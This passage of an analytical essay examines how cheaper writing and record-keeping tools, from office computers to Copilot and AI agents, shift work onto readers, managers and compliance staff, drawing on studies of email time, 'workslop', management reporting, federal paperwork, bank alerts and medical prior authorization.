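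Counting minutes also leaves out the difference in salaries. Attewell points out that an executive may finish a memo sooner by typing it personally than by handing it to a secretary, but the executive's time costs the firm more.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that email and the chat program Slack made communication so efficient that demand for quick replies grew sharply, until the average knowledge worker was interrupted every two minutes. This fits the idea that easier writing leads to more messages, but without a comparable figure for offices before email, we can't tell how much interruptions have increased.

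### A trial of AI in the inbox

An AI writing tool lowers w further, so it might again make documents longer and inboxes fuller. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails and documents and summarizes them and meetings. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them the tool for six months. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they measured behaviour from automatic logs. The results therefore don't depend on workers' judgments of their own productivity, the kind of judgment that had misled Pentland's auditors.

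Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They still replied to about 14 conversations a week, so there was no sign that the time saved led to more replies.

Time in meetings did not change, and any increase in the number of finished documents was too small to distinguish from chance. Only documents written jointly with colleagues showed a clear increase, of about one extra document per worker every 18 months.

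The logs did not record what anyone wrote, so the replies may have become longer or more polished. The trial was also a weak test of whether AI shifts work to readers, because firms could buy only 300 licences each, and the median worker with Copilot had just one close colleague who also had it. Any extra reading that these workers caused was spread across colleagues, most of whom were not using the tool. The workers themselves could use Copilot to help read their email, but most of the messages they received had been written without it.

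### Filling the hours that AI saves

Regular Copilot users gained about four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, but the logs don't record how they used that time. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, directly observed how people used such time at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They spent two days a week on site from April to December 2025, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and conducted more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers and other staff. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

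Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that AI had intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer breaks in the day. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, sometimes with AI agents running in the background during a meeting. Workers often enjoyed this at the time but, looking back, felt busier and more stretched. Ye warned that managers can come to expect the extra output, which pushes people to do still more.

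As with polishing, nobody ordered the additional work, and people took it on because starting it had become easy. But the researchers observed a single company and had no comparison group, so they cannot tell how many hours AI added. Some of the new tasks may have replaced a colleague's work. If a designer now writes code that an engineer used to write, the designer is busier, but the company may not be spending more hours on code.

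The Berkeley study doesn't contradict the Copilot trial, because a worker can spend less time on email and still have a longer day. The settings also differed, since the Berkeley researchers observed people with newer tools at a firm where everybody could use AI, while most Copilot users in the trial had few or no teammates who also had it.

### Poor AI output passed to colleagues

In August and September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 percent had received some in the past month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of all the work they received. They spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. The Decoder's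 *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40 percent of it came from coworkers and 18 percent went from staff to their managers.

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people, but this is far too high as an estimate of what AI added. Alex Liebscher, one of BetterUp's researchers, told AB magazine that each case takes the recipient about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. The recipient would have spent the other hour and a half or so on the sender's work anyway. Counting only the additional 20 minutes reduces the cost to about $32 a month, or $1.5 million a year for the large organization. That figure still leaves out the time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender half an hour, the firm would have saved ten minutes overall,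 even though the recipient lost twenty.

These are also recollections, and people remember annoying documents better than forgettable ones. Estimates of how many people send such work vary widely. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18 percent of those who use AI at work admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content, while BetterUp states in its own summary that 53 percent of employees do so at least some of the time. The difference may come from the wording of the survey questions or from who was counted.

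Microsoft's employees describe the same transfer of work. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 of them and asked an open question about what colleagues do well and badly when they use AI on work they pass on. About 990 gave answers that the researchers could classify. Of these, 187 (19 percent) complained about senders who left them to check claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the work. One objected to having to "do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". The researchers invited complaints and did not ask how often this happened, so 19 percent is the share who mentioned the problem, which may be more or less common than that.

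Wasting a reader's time does hurt the sender's reputation. In the BetterUp survey, about half the respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and 32 percent did not want to work with that person again. Fear of this reaction should make people more careful, at least with colleagues they depend on. In the Microsoft survey, 64 percent of those who answered the open question said a sender should read or check AI output before passing it on. Checking uses up some of the time AI saved the sender, but one person's check can spare twenty readers from doing the same.

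A damaged reputation can also encourage less useful polishing. Some of the Microsoft respondents treated stock phrases and formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the text. A worker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) edits AI-written reports before sending them to colleagues, cutting filler, replacing words the worker would not use in speech, and sometimes adding a grammatical error to seem human. Pentland's auditors used word processors to make their reports look more professional, whereas this worker spends time making reports look less perfect. One example cannot show how common this is, but here too, saved time is spent on changes that do not improve the content.

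### Can AI do the reading too?

AI can also shorten the messages it helped to lengthen. In the earlier example, the email drafted with AI took 163 minutes in total. If all twenty readers read a one-minute summary instead, the total would fall to 23 minutes, less than half of what the typed memo needed. Even if five of them then had to read the full text, the total would be 63 minutes. With this many readers, a small change in each person's reading time affects the total more than any change in writing time.

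*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that reading time falls. It analysed an earlier and slightly smaller sample from the same trial, with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Workers without Copilot spent 2.8 hours a week reading email, excluding other work in their inboxes. Access to Copilot reduced this by 12 minutes (7 percent), and workers who actually used it saved about half an hour (18 percent). They opened fewer messages and spent a little less time on each. They also replied faster, so they do not seem to have neglected their mail.

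The saving may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because people could get the content of an email from Copilot's chat window without opening the message, and time in that window might not have counted as reading email. Users also looked at 14 percent more Word documents that their colleagues were still editing, which the researchers interpret as giving feedback. That was only about one more document every three months, far too few to offset a saving of half an hour a week.

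The larger sample showed no sign that AI writers were overloading their teammates with email. If they were, Copilot should have saved less time on teams with more licences. It saved 1.4 hours a week on teams with an above-average share and 1.2 hours on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, even on the teams with more licences, an average of only 37 percent of close colleagues were using Copilot or able to use it.

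Summaries can also create work. One Microsoft employee wrote that a colleague had used AI to summarize a document and then asked its author whether the summary was correct. People may skip a meeting because an AI tool will take notes, but *The Fabricated Front* points out that this leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake in the notes. In the Copilot trial, workers with the tool became slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave them early.

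Since the trial ended, AI tools have become much better at both reading and writing, and the volume of AI-generated text has grown sharply among the heaviest users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's staff are not typical, because they face no limits on their use of AI, and much of what an agent generates never reaches a colleague. But the trial's 18 percent cut in reading time would be cancelled if people had just 22 percent more to read.

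## How computers added managers, reports and decisions

The United States had almost twice as many managers in 1988 as in 1972, and Attewell thinks computers helped cause the increase. Managers order many of an office's documents, and they can order more when figures become easier to collect. Many people expected computers to reduce the number of managers instead. In 1988 the management theorist Peter Drucker argued that whole layers of managers neither made decisions nor led anyone but only relayed information, so companies that learned to use computers could do without them. Laudon and Marr (1995) quote this prediction and several similar ones in *Information Technology and Occupational Structure*.

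### From cheap data to more staff

Companies first used computers for routine transactions such as billing. In the 1970s and 1980s they spent heavily on management information systems, which gather figures on a firm's performance and report them to managers. Attewell traces the demand for these systems to the frustration of senior executives, who often find that subordinates ignore or delay their orders. Executives respond by seeking tighter control through rules, supervision and measurement. Business schools were also teaching managers that they could make rigorous decisions if they had enough numbers, and managers asked for more numbers once computers made them easier to produce.

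Every new measure makes work for whoever has to record it. Japanese factories that ordered parts only as they needed them used coloured balls to signal that a job was complete or that materials were running low, which took almost no record-keeping. Many American factories instead used planning software, which required employees to type in stock reports and scan bar codes on parts.

Other people have to interpret the results. Attewell counts both groups as part of the cost of management information, along with the hours managers spend studying the reports. Companies also need staff to run the systems. More than a million Americans worked in computer occupations by 1989, and an unknown number of other employees spent part of their time helping colleagues with their computers.

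Managers then began to expect numbers in requests. In several firms Attewell studied, almost anyone who wanted a new machine had to submit a spreadsheet model of its costs and benefits, often with pie charts. Managers spent many hours on these proposals, often at home, where an earlier generation might have written a short memo. As with neat typesetting, departments may feel they have to keep up with their rivals even if the models don't improve decisions.

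Cheaper information processing also allows a firm to run a more complicated business. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) cites research by Geoffrey Brooke, who argued that lower processing costs had enabled companies to sell more products in more variations. A shirt maker that goes from one colour and size to five colours and six sizes has thirty products to price and keep in stock. Customers may value the choice, but the firm's staff have many more decisions to make.

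Attewell reports two estimates of the share of computing that served managers. Strassmann put the managerial share of computing costs at 64 percent, with the rest going to operations such as taking orders. Weill studied 33 business units that made valves and classed 56 percent of their computing investment as informational. Another 22 percent was transactional, for tasks such as entering orders and paying bills. The rest was strategic investment, which firms hoped would win sales.

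Neither estimate is precise. Weill's informational category includes email and accounting, so it overstates what firms spent on reports for managers. Attewell also gives a ratio of 18 to 1 between managerial and operational spending in most of the firms Strassmann surveyed. A managerial share of 64 percent implies a ratio of only 1.8 to 1, so the 18 may be 1.8 with a misplaced decimal point. Still, both estimates suggest that by the 1980s more than half of business computing was for something other than processing transactions.

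### Clerks and managers in the statistics

If management information creates office jobs, those jobs should appear some time after the computers, because a firm needs time to build new reports and reorganize around them. In *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, Osterman (1986) looked for this delay in 40 American industries between 1972 and 1978. For each 10 percent increase in an industry's stock of computers, clerical employment fell by 1.8 percent, after adjusting for changes in output and wages. Managerial employment also fell, though by less. If the same relationship held for larger increases, doubling the stock of computers would have cut clerical jobs by about 12 percent.

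Most of the losses came in the first few years. Employment of clerks and managers then rose again, though not by enough to cancel the earlier losses. Osterman took this as support for what he called the bureaucratic reorganization hypothesis, that firms restructure after computerizing and need more office staff to run the new structure. He had adjusted for output, so growing sales probably don't explain the recovery.

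Osterman's data end in 1978, before personal computers and spreadsheets reached most managers. National figures cover the next decade but don't separate the effect of computers from other causes. Attewell reports that the number of American managers rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988. He warns that the government changed its occupational definitions in 1982, so earlier and later counts are not strictly comparable.

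The percentages that Laudon and Marr took from the Bureau of Labor Statistics help to show how much this matters:

| Year | Clerical workers, share of employment | Managers, share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 17.4% | 10.5% |
| 1975 | 16.2% | 9.4% |
| 1980 | 16.8% | 10.3% |
| 1985 | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| 1990 | 15.6% | 12.4% |

A 1972 revision of the categories explains at least some of the drop between 1970 and 1975. After that, managers' share rose by 0.9 percentage points in the five years before the 1982 change, 1.1 points in the five years that include it and 1.0 points in the next five, so the 1982 definitions probably added little to the growth.

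Some of the growth in managerial jobs reflects a larger workforce. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of managers rose by 84 percent, while total employment rose by 35 percent. If the number of managers had grown at the same rate as total employment, there would have been about 10.9 million of them in 1991. There were 15 million, so workforce growth doesn't explain about four million of those jobs.

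The economists Bailey and Chakrabarti suggested that as competition became fiercer, firms had used the savings from computers to hire more people in sales and marketing. Attewell tested this in manufacturing, finance and services, and found that sales staff had grown far less than managers. That makes competition for customers a poor explanation for the growth in administration, but it doesn't show that computers were responsible.

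His most direct example is a leading insurance firm that introduced email and other office automation to hold down administrative costs. Many clerical jobs disappeared, but the firm created many managerial ones. Managers earn more than clerks, so a firm that replaces clerks with managers may have a smaller staff and still save little on payroll.

Other organizations cut managers instead. Laudon and Marr cite a company, described by Applegate and Cash, where 40 percent of the managers lost their jobs within weeks of the arrival of a new executive information system. The system did the work of analysts and middle managers who had produced charts and commented on operations. A better reporting system can eliminate a manager's job if that job consists of preparing reports.

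Laudon and Marr also followed three government agencies through about fifteen years of heavy computerization. Administrative staff, their nearest equivalent to managers, fell as a share of employees by about ten percentage points at the Internal Revenue Service, six at the Social Security Administration and two at the FBI. This seems to contradict Attewell, but the number of administrators at the Internal Revenue Service stayed almost the same, because total staff grew by 38 percent while the administrators' share fell from 33 to 23 percent. At Social Security, Congress and the White House had demanded a 25 percent cut in staff in return for paying for new computers. The administrative category also covered more than half the staff at Social Security and the FBI, so it must have included many people who managed nobody.

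Across the whole federal government, administrative jobs grew by 55 percent between 1974 and 1991, while clerical jobs fell by 25 percent. The insurance firm's workforce changed in a similar way, although the federal agencies had renamed some clerical jobs as technical ones. Laudon and Marr conclude that how intensively an organization uses computers is a poor predictor of its mix of occupations, because budgets, politics and management strategy matter too. Their results are compatible with Attewell's mechanism, but they show that employers can stop it by refusing to pay for more managers.

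### One clerk for two truck drivers

Adding office staff is not necessarily wasteful. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a firm that buys delivery-scheduling software and can then replace two truck drivers with one clerk. If the firm had 20 drivers and 2 clerks, it now has 18 drivers and 3 clerks. Its office staff has grown by half, but it makes the same deliveries with 21 people instead of 22. Output per office worker has fallen, while output per worker in the whole firm has risen by about 5 percent.

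Brynjolfsson cites some evidence for this pattern from Berndt and Morrison, who found that computer investment in manufacturing was associated with more white-collar workers and fewer blue-collar ones. But the figures would look the same if firms had hired office staff they didn't need while other machines replaced production workers. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the firm as a whole did better.

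Weill had that information for the valve makers he studied. Units that invested more in transactional computing earned a higher return on their assets and needed less non-production labour for the same sales. Informational computing, the largest category, had no relation to any measure of performance. Strassmann similarly found that some of the most successful firms spent a larger share of their computing budgets on operations. Brynjolfsson's example, scheduling software, belongs with operations. It is therefore a good argument for employing the clerk who runs the software, but a much weaker one for employing the analyst who reports monthly on how the schedule performed.

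Weill studied only 33 units, though, and could easily have missed a modest benefit from management information. Reports can also prevent an occasional expensive mistake, a benefit that might not show up in five years of data. These samples are too small to show how all this office work affected national productivity.

### Do spreadsheets improve decisions?

Management reports could be worth their cost if they led to better decisions. Davis, Kottemann and Remus tested this for what-if analysis, a popular tool in which a manager changes a figure in a spreadsheet model and sees how the predicted result changes. They asked managers and business students to make production scheduling decisions. Some could try out alternatives on a Lotus spreadsheet, while others decided without help.

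The spreadsheet users' decisions were no better than those of people without one, and in some experiments they were worse. Yet the users were convinced the spreadsheet had helped them, and they continued to overrate it even when the researchers told them about its practical limitations. Davis, Kottemann and colleagues (1996) report in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* that the users also took significantly longer. When the researchers also offered a simple but powerful decision rule, people judged it no more effective than their own what-if analysis.

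Davis and colleagues proposed two reasons for the overconfidence. Typing in scenarios takes effort, and people who take an active part in something tend to overestimate their control over the outcome. Seeing many simulated outcomes, some of them good, may also make success easier to imagine and so seem more likely. The second reason would apply even if somebody else ran the scenarios.

Other researchers had found that what-if analysis sometimes improved decisions, and a production-scheduling exercise leaves out much of what managers use spreadsheets for, such as persuading a bank to lend them money. But the experiments help explain why demand for analysis can grow without much evidence that it works. The spreadsheet users judged the tool by how it made them feel about their work, like Pentland's auditors, who thought word processing had improved their cases. Managers who feel better informed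 after each report will probably order more of them.

### More options to choose among

In the late 1990s the economist Stephen Roach wrote in *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that job growth had slowed sharply in back offices but remained fairly strong among managers and professionals. He argued that computers could replace people who processed information but not people who were paid to think, "barring near-miraculous breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". AI agents can now do much of the work that Attewell described, including collecting the figures, interpreting them and writing the proposal.

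AI agents should reduce the time each analysis takes, but they also make many more analyses worth requesting. Suppose a company's employees submit 10 proposals a month for new projects. Each takes six hours to prepare and one hour for the director to judge, for a total of 70 hours. With AI, each proposal takes half an hour to prepare, and employees submit 40. The total falls to 60 hours, but the director's share rises from 10 hours to 40, a full working week. The company may then hire a deputy director, even though it spends less time on proposals overall.

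Earlier design software had a similar effect. Attewell cites Salzman's finding that when computers made drafting easier, engineers produced more drawings before settling on a design. Each additional drawing took little effort to produce, but somebody had to compare it with the others.

Science offers some early evidence of what happens when AI makes ideas easier to generate. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as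 physical experiments or data collection.

A growing backlog fits the idea that AI is adding options faster than people can test them. But the survey recorded scientists' impressions, and a backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost staff or funding. Hall notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. The quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank may include people who test their ideas on a computer, which AI can also speed up.

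A longer list of untested ideas isn't necessarily a problem either. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a month, it will probably learn more by choosing them from a hundred hypotheses than from twelve, as long as it can recognize the promising ones without spending too long on the rest. The amount of extra work AI's ideas create therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone can reject the bad ones.

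Scientists' messages to ChatGPT suggest that they use AI for both parts of this work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When looking for a direction, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Two of the three researchers work for OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there, but the messages record behaviour more directly than a survey would.

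AI can also help rank its own suggestions. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a system in which AI agents debate biomedical hypotheses and rank them. Experts still decided which ones received laboratory time. Each simulation or round of debate before that decision also costs money, so someone has to decide how much computing to spend on choosing. In the 40-proposal example, an AI ranking that let the director read only the best ten would bring the director's time back to 10 hours and the company's total down to 30 hours. Whether that is wise depends on how often the ranking leaves out a proposal the director would have wanted.

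Companies will find this harder to judge than laboratories do. An experiment usually gives scientists some idea whether a hypothesis was right, but a company seldom learns how a rejected project would have turned out. A director who considers 40 options instead of 10 may therefore feel more confident, as people in the spreadsheet experiments did, without finding out whether the choice was better.

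Brynjolfsson also noted that managers had formed their habits before computers. In 1960 it was sensible to get all readily available information before making a decision, because there was little of it. Thirty years later the same rule could give a manager more reports than anyone could read, and each person who had to deal with them became a bottleneck that faster computers could not remove. With AI agents, almost any analysis is readily available, so a manager who still follows that rule will never finish reading. The alternative is to decide in advance how many options to consider, which takes no technology but requires managers to accept leaving some available information unused.

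## Why cheap records lead to more reporting and compliance

Managers who order too many reports use up the time of their own organization's staff, but customers and regulators can order reports that another organization's staff have to prepare. Such orders create much of the work of compliance, which means meeting the requirements of regulators, insurers, customers or courts and proving that they have been met. A computer in one office can therefore create work in another office that had no say in buying it.

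### Duplicate bills in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, American hospitals and doctors' offices were installing computers to produce their bills. According to Attewell, the computers generated far more duplicate bills, which patients sent to their insurers for payment. Clerks who processed claims by hand had to avoid paying for the same treatment twice, so each duplicate took up their time even though the insurer owed nothing for it. Insurers responded by installing expensive mainframe systems that let clerks process claims interactively, instead of by hand or in batches.

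Around the same time, employers who bought health insurance for their staff began asking insurers to break down all spending by medical procedure and by patient. Insurers had never supplied such reports because compiling them by hand from paper files was not feasible. Once some insurers could produce them by computer, those that couldn't began losing clients.

The hospitals wanted cheaper billing, the insurers wanted to stop paying twice, and the employers wanted to know what they were buying. None of them set out to increase paperwork. Attewell gives no counts of bills, reports or clerks, and he mentions that insurers had other reasons to computerize. The case is good evidence of how work spreads from one organization to the next, but it doesn't show how many hours of work were added.

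Other customers came to expect more information too. People wanted to check their bank accounts at any hour, and users of overnight delivery services wanted to know where their packages were. Government asked for more detail from hospitals, banks and military contractors. Attewell points out that a firm often can't recover the cost of supplying this information, either because the law requires it or because competitors offer it free. Similarly, customers loved cash machines, but banks couldn't charge much for them once every bank had them. Customers also withdrew smaller sums more often, which gave banks more transactions to process.

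### Asking for data that someone else pays for

A supplier's costs can limit reporting even when customers pay nothing for the reports, because the supplier can refuse to produce them. Before insurers had computers, an employer who asked for an itemized report that its insurer couldn't produce had no better insurer to turn to. Businesses can't refuse a regulator so easily, but they can complain to politicians that a new form will take them weeks. That complaint is less convincing when software can fill in the form.

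Suppose a regulator wants an annual report from every firm in an industry. Each report is worth $300 to the regulator but would take a firm 20 hours to prepare, which costs $800 at $40 an hour. The firms object and the regulator gives up. Then software cuts the work to two hours, or $80, and the regulator gets its reports. So far this is a gain, since each report is worth more than it costs.

But the regulator now asks for the report every month. Each of the 11 additional reports costs the firm $80 and is worth only $30 to the regulator, so a regulator that had to pay firms for the reports would have stopped at one. Over a year, the firm spends 24 hours on reports, more than the 20 hours it had successfully opposed. The 12 reports cost the firm $960 and are worth $630 to the regulator.

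The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 tries to make U.S. federal agencies consider how much work their requests for information create. An agency that wants information from the public has to justify its request, estimate how many hours people will spend on it, and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff. But the Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that this process takes so long that agencies postpone or abandon collecting data that would improve policy.

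### Federal paperwork since 1980

The agencies' estimates form one of the few long series on compliance work. In 2023 they totaled 10.5 billion hours, equal to about 5.25 million full-time jobs at 2,000 hours a year. Most of those hours were for the Treasury, mainly for tax returns and the records that support them. The total was seven times the 1980 total, but much of the growth came from changes in what agencies counted and how they counted it.

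| Fiscal year | Reported hours (billions) | Main change in measurement since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.5 | – |
| 1983 | 2.0 | Procurement, labelling and existing regulations added |
| 1987 | 1.9 | Defense Department estimates reduced |
| 1998 | over 7 | New formula for tax forms added 3.4 billion |
| 2009 | 9.9 | – |
| 2017 | 11.5 | – |
| 2020 | 11.6 | – |
| 2021 | 10.0 | Business tax returns re-estimated, removing over 2 billion |
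| 2023 | 10.5 | – |

The early figures come from GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (1998) explains that the total nearly tripled in 1989 because the Internal Revenue Service adopted a new formula, which did not change anyone's actual burden. The new formula and the categories added in 1983 account for roughly three quarters of the reported growth between 1980 and 1998.

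GAO's *Paperwork Reduction* (1989) looked more closely at the 1980s, when personal computers were spreading through offices. It found little real change in the paperwork the federal government required of businesses. Between 1985 and 1987, hours spent on regulation and compliance rose by 3 to 4 percent, and applications for benefits grew faster. If cheap records caused a surge in federal paperwork requirements, the surge came after 1987.

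The series may also miss the effect of computers on the time each form takes. The 1989 formula estimated hours partly from the number of lines on a tax form, using survey data from 1984. The Internal Revenue Service later acknowledged that tax software might have made these data obsolete. If a program filled in half the lines, taxpayers would save time, but the formula would still count the same hours. The old estimates for tax forms are therefore closer to a measure of how much information the government requested than of how long taxpayers spent providing it. When the Treasury re-estimated the hours spent on business returns in 2021, it removed more hours than the whole government had reported in 1980.

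A rival explanation for the growth of compliance work is that politics, scandals and lawsuits produce new rules regardless of what records cost. The Office of Management and Budget's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2018-2021* (2023) allows a rough test, because it separates changes in what agencies asked for from changes in their estimates. Over those four years, new laws added a net 61 million hours and agency decisions added 399 million, for a total of 460 million, or about 4 percent of the hours reported for 2017.

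The pandemic accounts for all of this increase. The 2020 relief law added 170 million hours at the Treasury, and pandemic policies in 2021 added about 320 million at the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services. Without these additions, the government's requirements would have taken slightly less time in 2021 than in 2017, even though software kept improving. The tax reform passed in 2017 helped by cutting 191 million hours. These large changes followed political decisions rather than the price of keeping records.

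An earlier example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where paperwork grew after a 1995 law told agencies to cut it, with a target of 25 percent by 1998. Other agencies reported cuts of nearly 21 percent, though some may have lowered their estimates because that was easier than dropping forms. The IRS's total rose by 7.5 percent over the same years. The agency attributed this to new legislation and economic growth, and more than half of the increase came from additional partnership returns.

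Cheap records probably affect the details of a rule more than whether the rule exists. Congress may require grant recipients to report on their results, but the agency often decides how frequently and in how much depth. In 2020 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, asked people and businesses for more feedback on its services, which more than doubled the paperwork it imposed. A survey is cheap to send, and the people who answer it put in most of the time it takes.

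In the 2023 figures from the Office of Management and Budget's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024), new laws added 49 million hours of paperwork and agency decisions added 16 million. Adjustments to the estimates added another 171 million. These adjustments reflect better measurement as well as growth in the number of people who have to fill in a form, such as retired people applying for Social Security. Paperwork can therefore grow without new rules or longer forms.

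None of these figures cover reports that one company demands from another, like those the employers wanted from insurers. A large customer can send its suppliers a questionnaire without first justifying it to the Office of Management and Budget. Cheap records may therefore have had a stronger effect on private demands than on federal ones.

### Alerts for money laundering

Banks have to look for suspicious payments as well as report them, and software lets them check every transaction. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank generally reports any cash deposit over $10,000. It also files a suspicious activity report on payments of $5,000 or more that it suspects may involve a crime. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects these reports, counted 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 20.6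 million and 4.3 million three years earlier.

Most of the work of reporting suspicious activity happens before a bank files a report. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large banks that belong to the institute, which lobbies for them. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. For this and related work, they employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion, and some used more than 20 computer systems.

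Even good detection software will produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 should be reported. Its software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the rest, which is about 20,000 false alarms. Staff will then find something worth reporting in about 4 percent of alerts, as the surveyed banks did.

A bank also has good reason to make its software oversensitive, because missing a criminal can lead to a heavy fine, while a false alarm takes only some staff time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. Screening for people and companies under US sanctions is an even more extreme case. The 19 banks employed over 915 people for it, but at the median bank only about one in 2.5 million checks found a true match.

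Some alerts exist because of other reporting rules. Customers may split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid a cash report, a practice called structuring, so banks have to look for that too. At the banks that recorded the reasons for their alerts, 18 percent of alerts concerned structuring.

FinCEN estimated that each suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours. The banks' figure is 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The estimates differ largely because they count different work. Bank Policy Institute (2024) divided the annual working hours of all the staff involved by the number of reports filed, so its figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't result in a report. If there are 24 such alerts for each report, as in 2017, about 50 minutes per alert would explain the difference.

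The 4.8 million reports from 2025 would take under 10 million hours at 1.98 hours each, but over 100 million hours at 21.41 hours each, equivalent to more than 50,000 full-time jobs. The second total is probably too high, because casinos, money-transfer shops and small banks may not work as large banks do. But an estimate that excludes false alarms omits most of the labour that automated detection creates.

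The surveyed banks doubt that all this effort is useful. At the median bank that kept records, law enforcement followed up on only 4 percent of suspicious activity reports. That understates their use, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. Investigators and other authorized users searched FinCEN's data nearly 64 million times in 2025. In 89 percent of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one bank report or similar filing. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since an investigator may find a report on somebody already under suspicion. Only 11.7 percent of investigations began with a filing. Cato Institute (2026), which opposes much of this reporting, notes that the reports' value has fallen for four years in a row.

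Banks' obligation to file reports came from politics, though cheap records may help explain why they file so many. Congress passed the original law before most banks had computers that could monitor payments, then extended it in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and again in 2020. The number of cash reports also depends heavily on the dollar thresholds that lawmakers and regulators chose. A GAO review cites FinCEN's estimate that doubling the thresholds would have reduced cash reports by 65 percent in 2018. When a threshold stays fixed, inflation pushes more ordinary payments above it every year.

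Doubling the thresholds would have reduced suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent, because the number of reports depends more on how thoroughly a bank searches than on the thresholds. A bank with paper ledgers could not have examined every payment, so no regulator could reasonably have blamed it for missing a pattern spread over thousands of them. The duty to look for criminals came from politics, but cheap computing made such searches practical and so raised the standard for how thorough a bank should be.

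An AI agent that gathered a customer's history and drafted a conclusion might cut the time staff spend on an alert from 50 minutes to five. Staff hours would fall by 90 percent if the number of alerts stayed the same. But staff would then have time for more alerts, so the bank could make its software more sensitive, and its regulator might expect it to. The number of alerts would have to rise tenfold to use up the entire saving. That is a large increase, but it is less implausible than it sounds, because software generates the alerts and a missed crime can cost the bank millions.

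### Medical notes and insurance approvals

Insurers still influence what American doctors record. A medical note helps a doctor remember a visit, but an insurer may also use it to decide whether to pay, and a court may examine it if something goes wrong. Doctors therefore have reason to record details they don't need for treatment. With electronic records, they can insert standard text or copy passages from an earlier note, which takes seconds but leaves more for the next doctor to read.

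AI tools can now listen to a medical visit and draft the note. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) describes this as part of a wider change in which professionals say what they want and a machine writes the official record. Hua argues that the main constraint on the work then becomes evaluating text rather than producing it.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends six minutes writing each note, or two hours in total. If AI drafts the notes and the doctor takes two minutes to check each one, the total falls to 40 minutes. If the drafts are twice as long and take four minutes each to check, the total is 80 minutes. The doctor still saves 40 minutes a day, but people who read the longer notes lose time, as they do with longer emails. The number of notes, however, can't grow much faster than the number of visits.

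Requests for approval have no such natural limit. For some treatments, an insurer requires the doctor to get its permission first, a process called prior authorization. The clinic has to explain why the patient needs the treatment, and the insurer has to pay someone to assess the explanation. This expense gives the insurer a reason to exempt treatments it would nearly always approve.

If both sides use AI, this restraint weakens. Suppose an insurer requires approval for 100 treatments a month at one clinic. Each request takes the clinic 30 minutes and the insurer 15, for a total of 75 hours a month. With AI, the clinic needs five minutes per request, and the insurer's software approves four out of five without human review. The insurer then extends the requirement to 400 treatments. The clinic now spends 33 hours a month and the insurer 20, so the total falls by almost a third even though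 requests have quadrupled.

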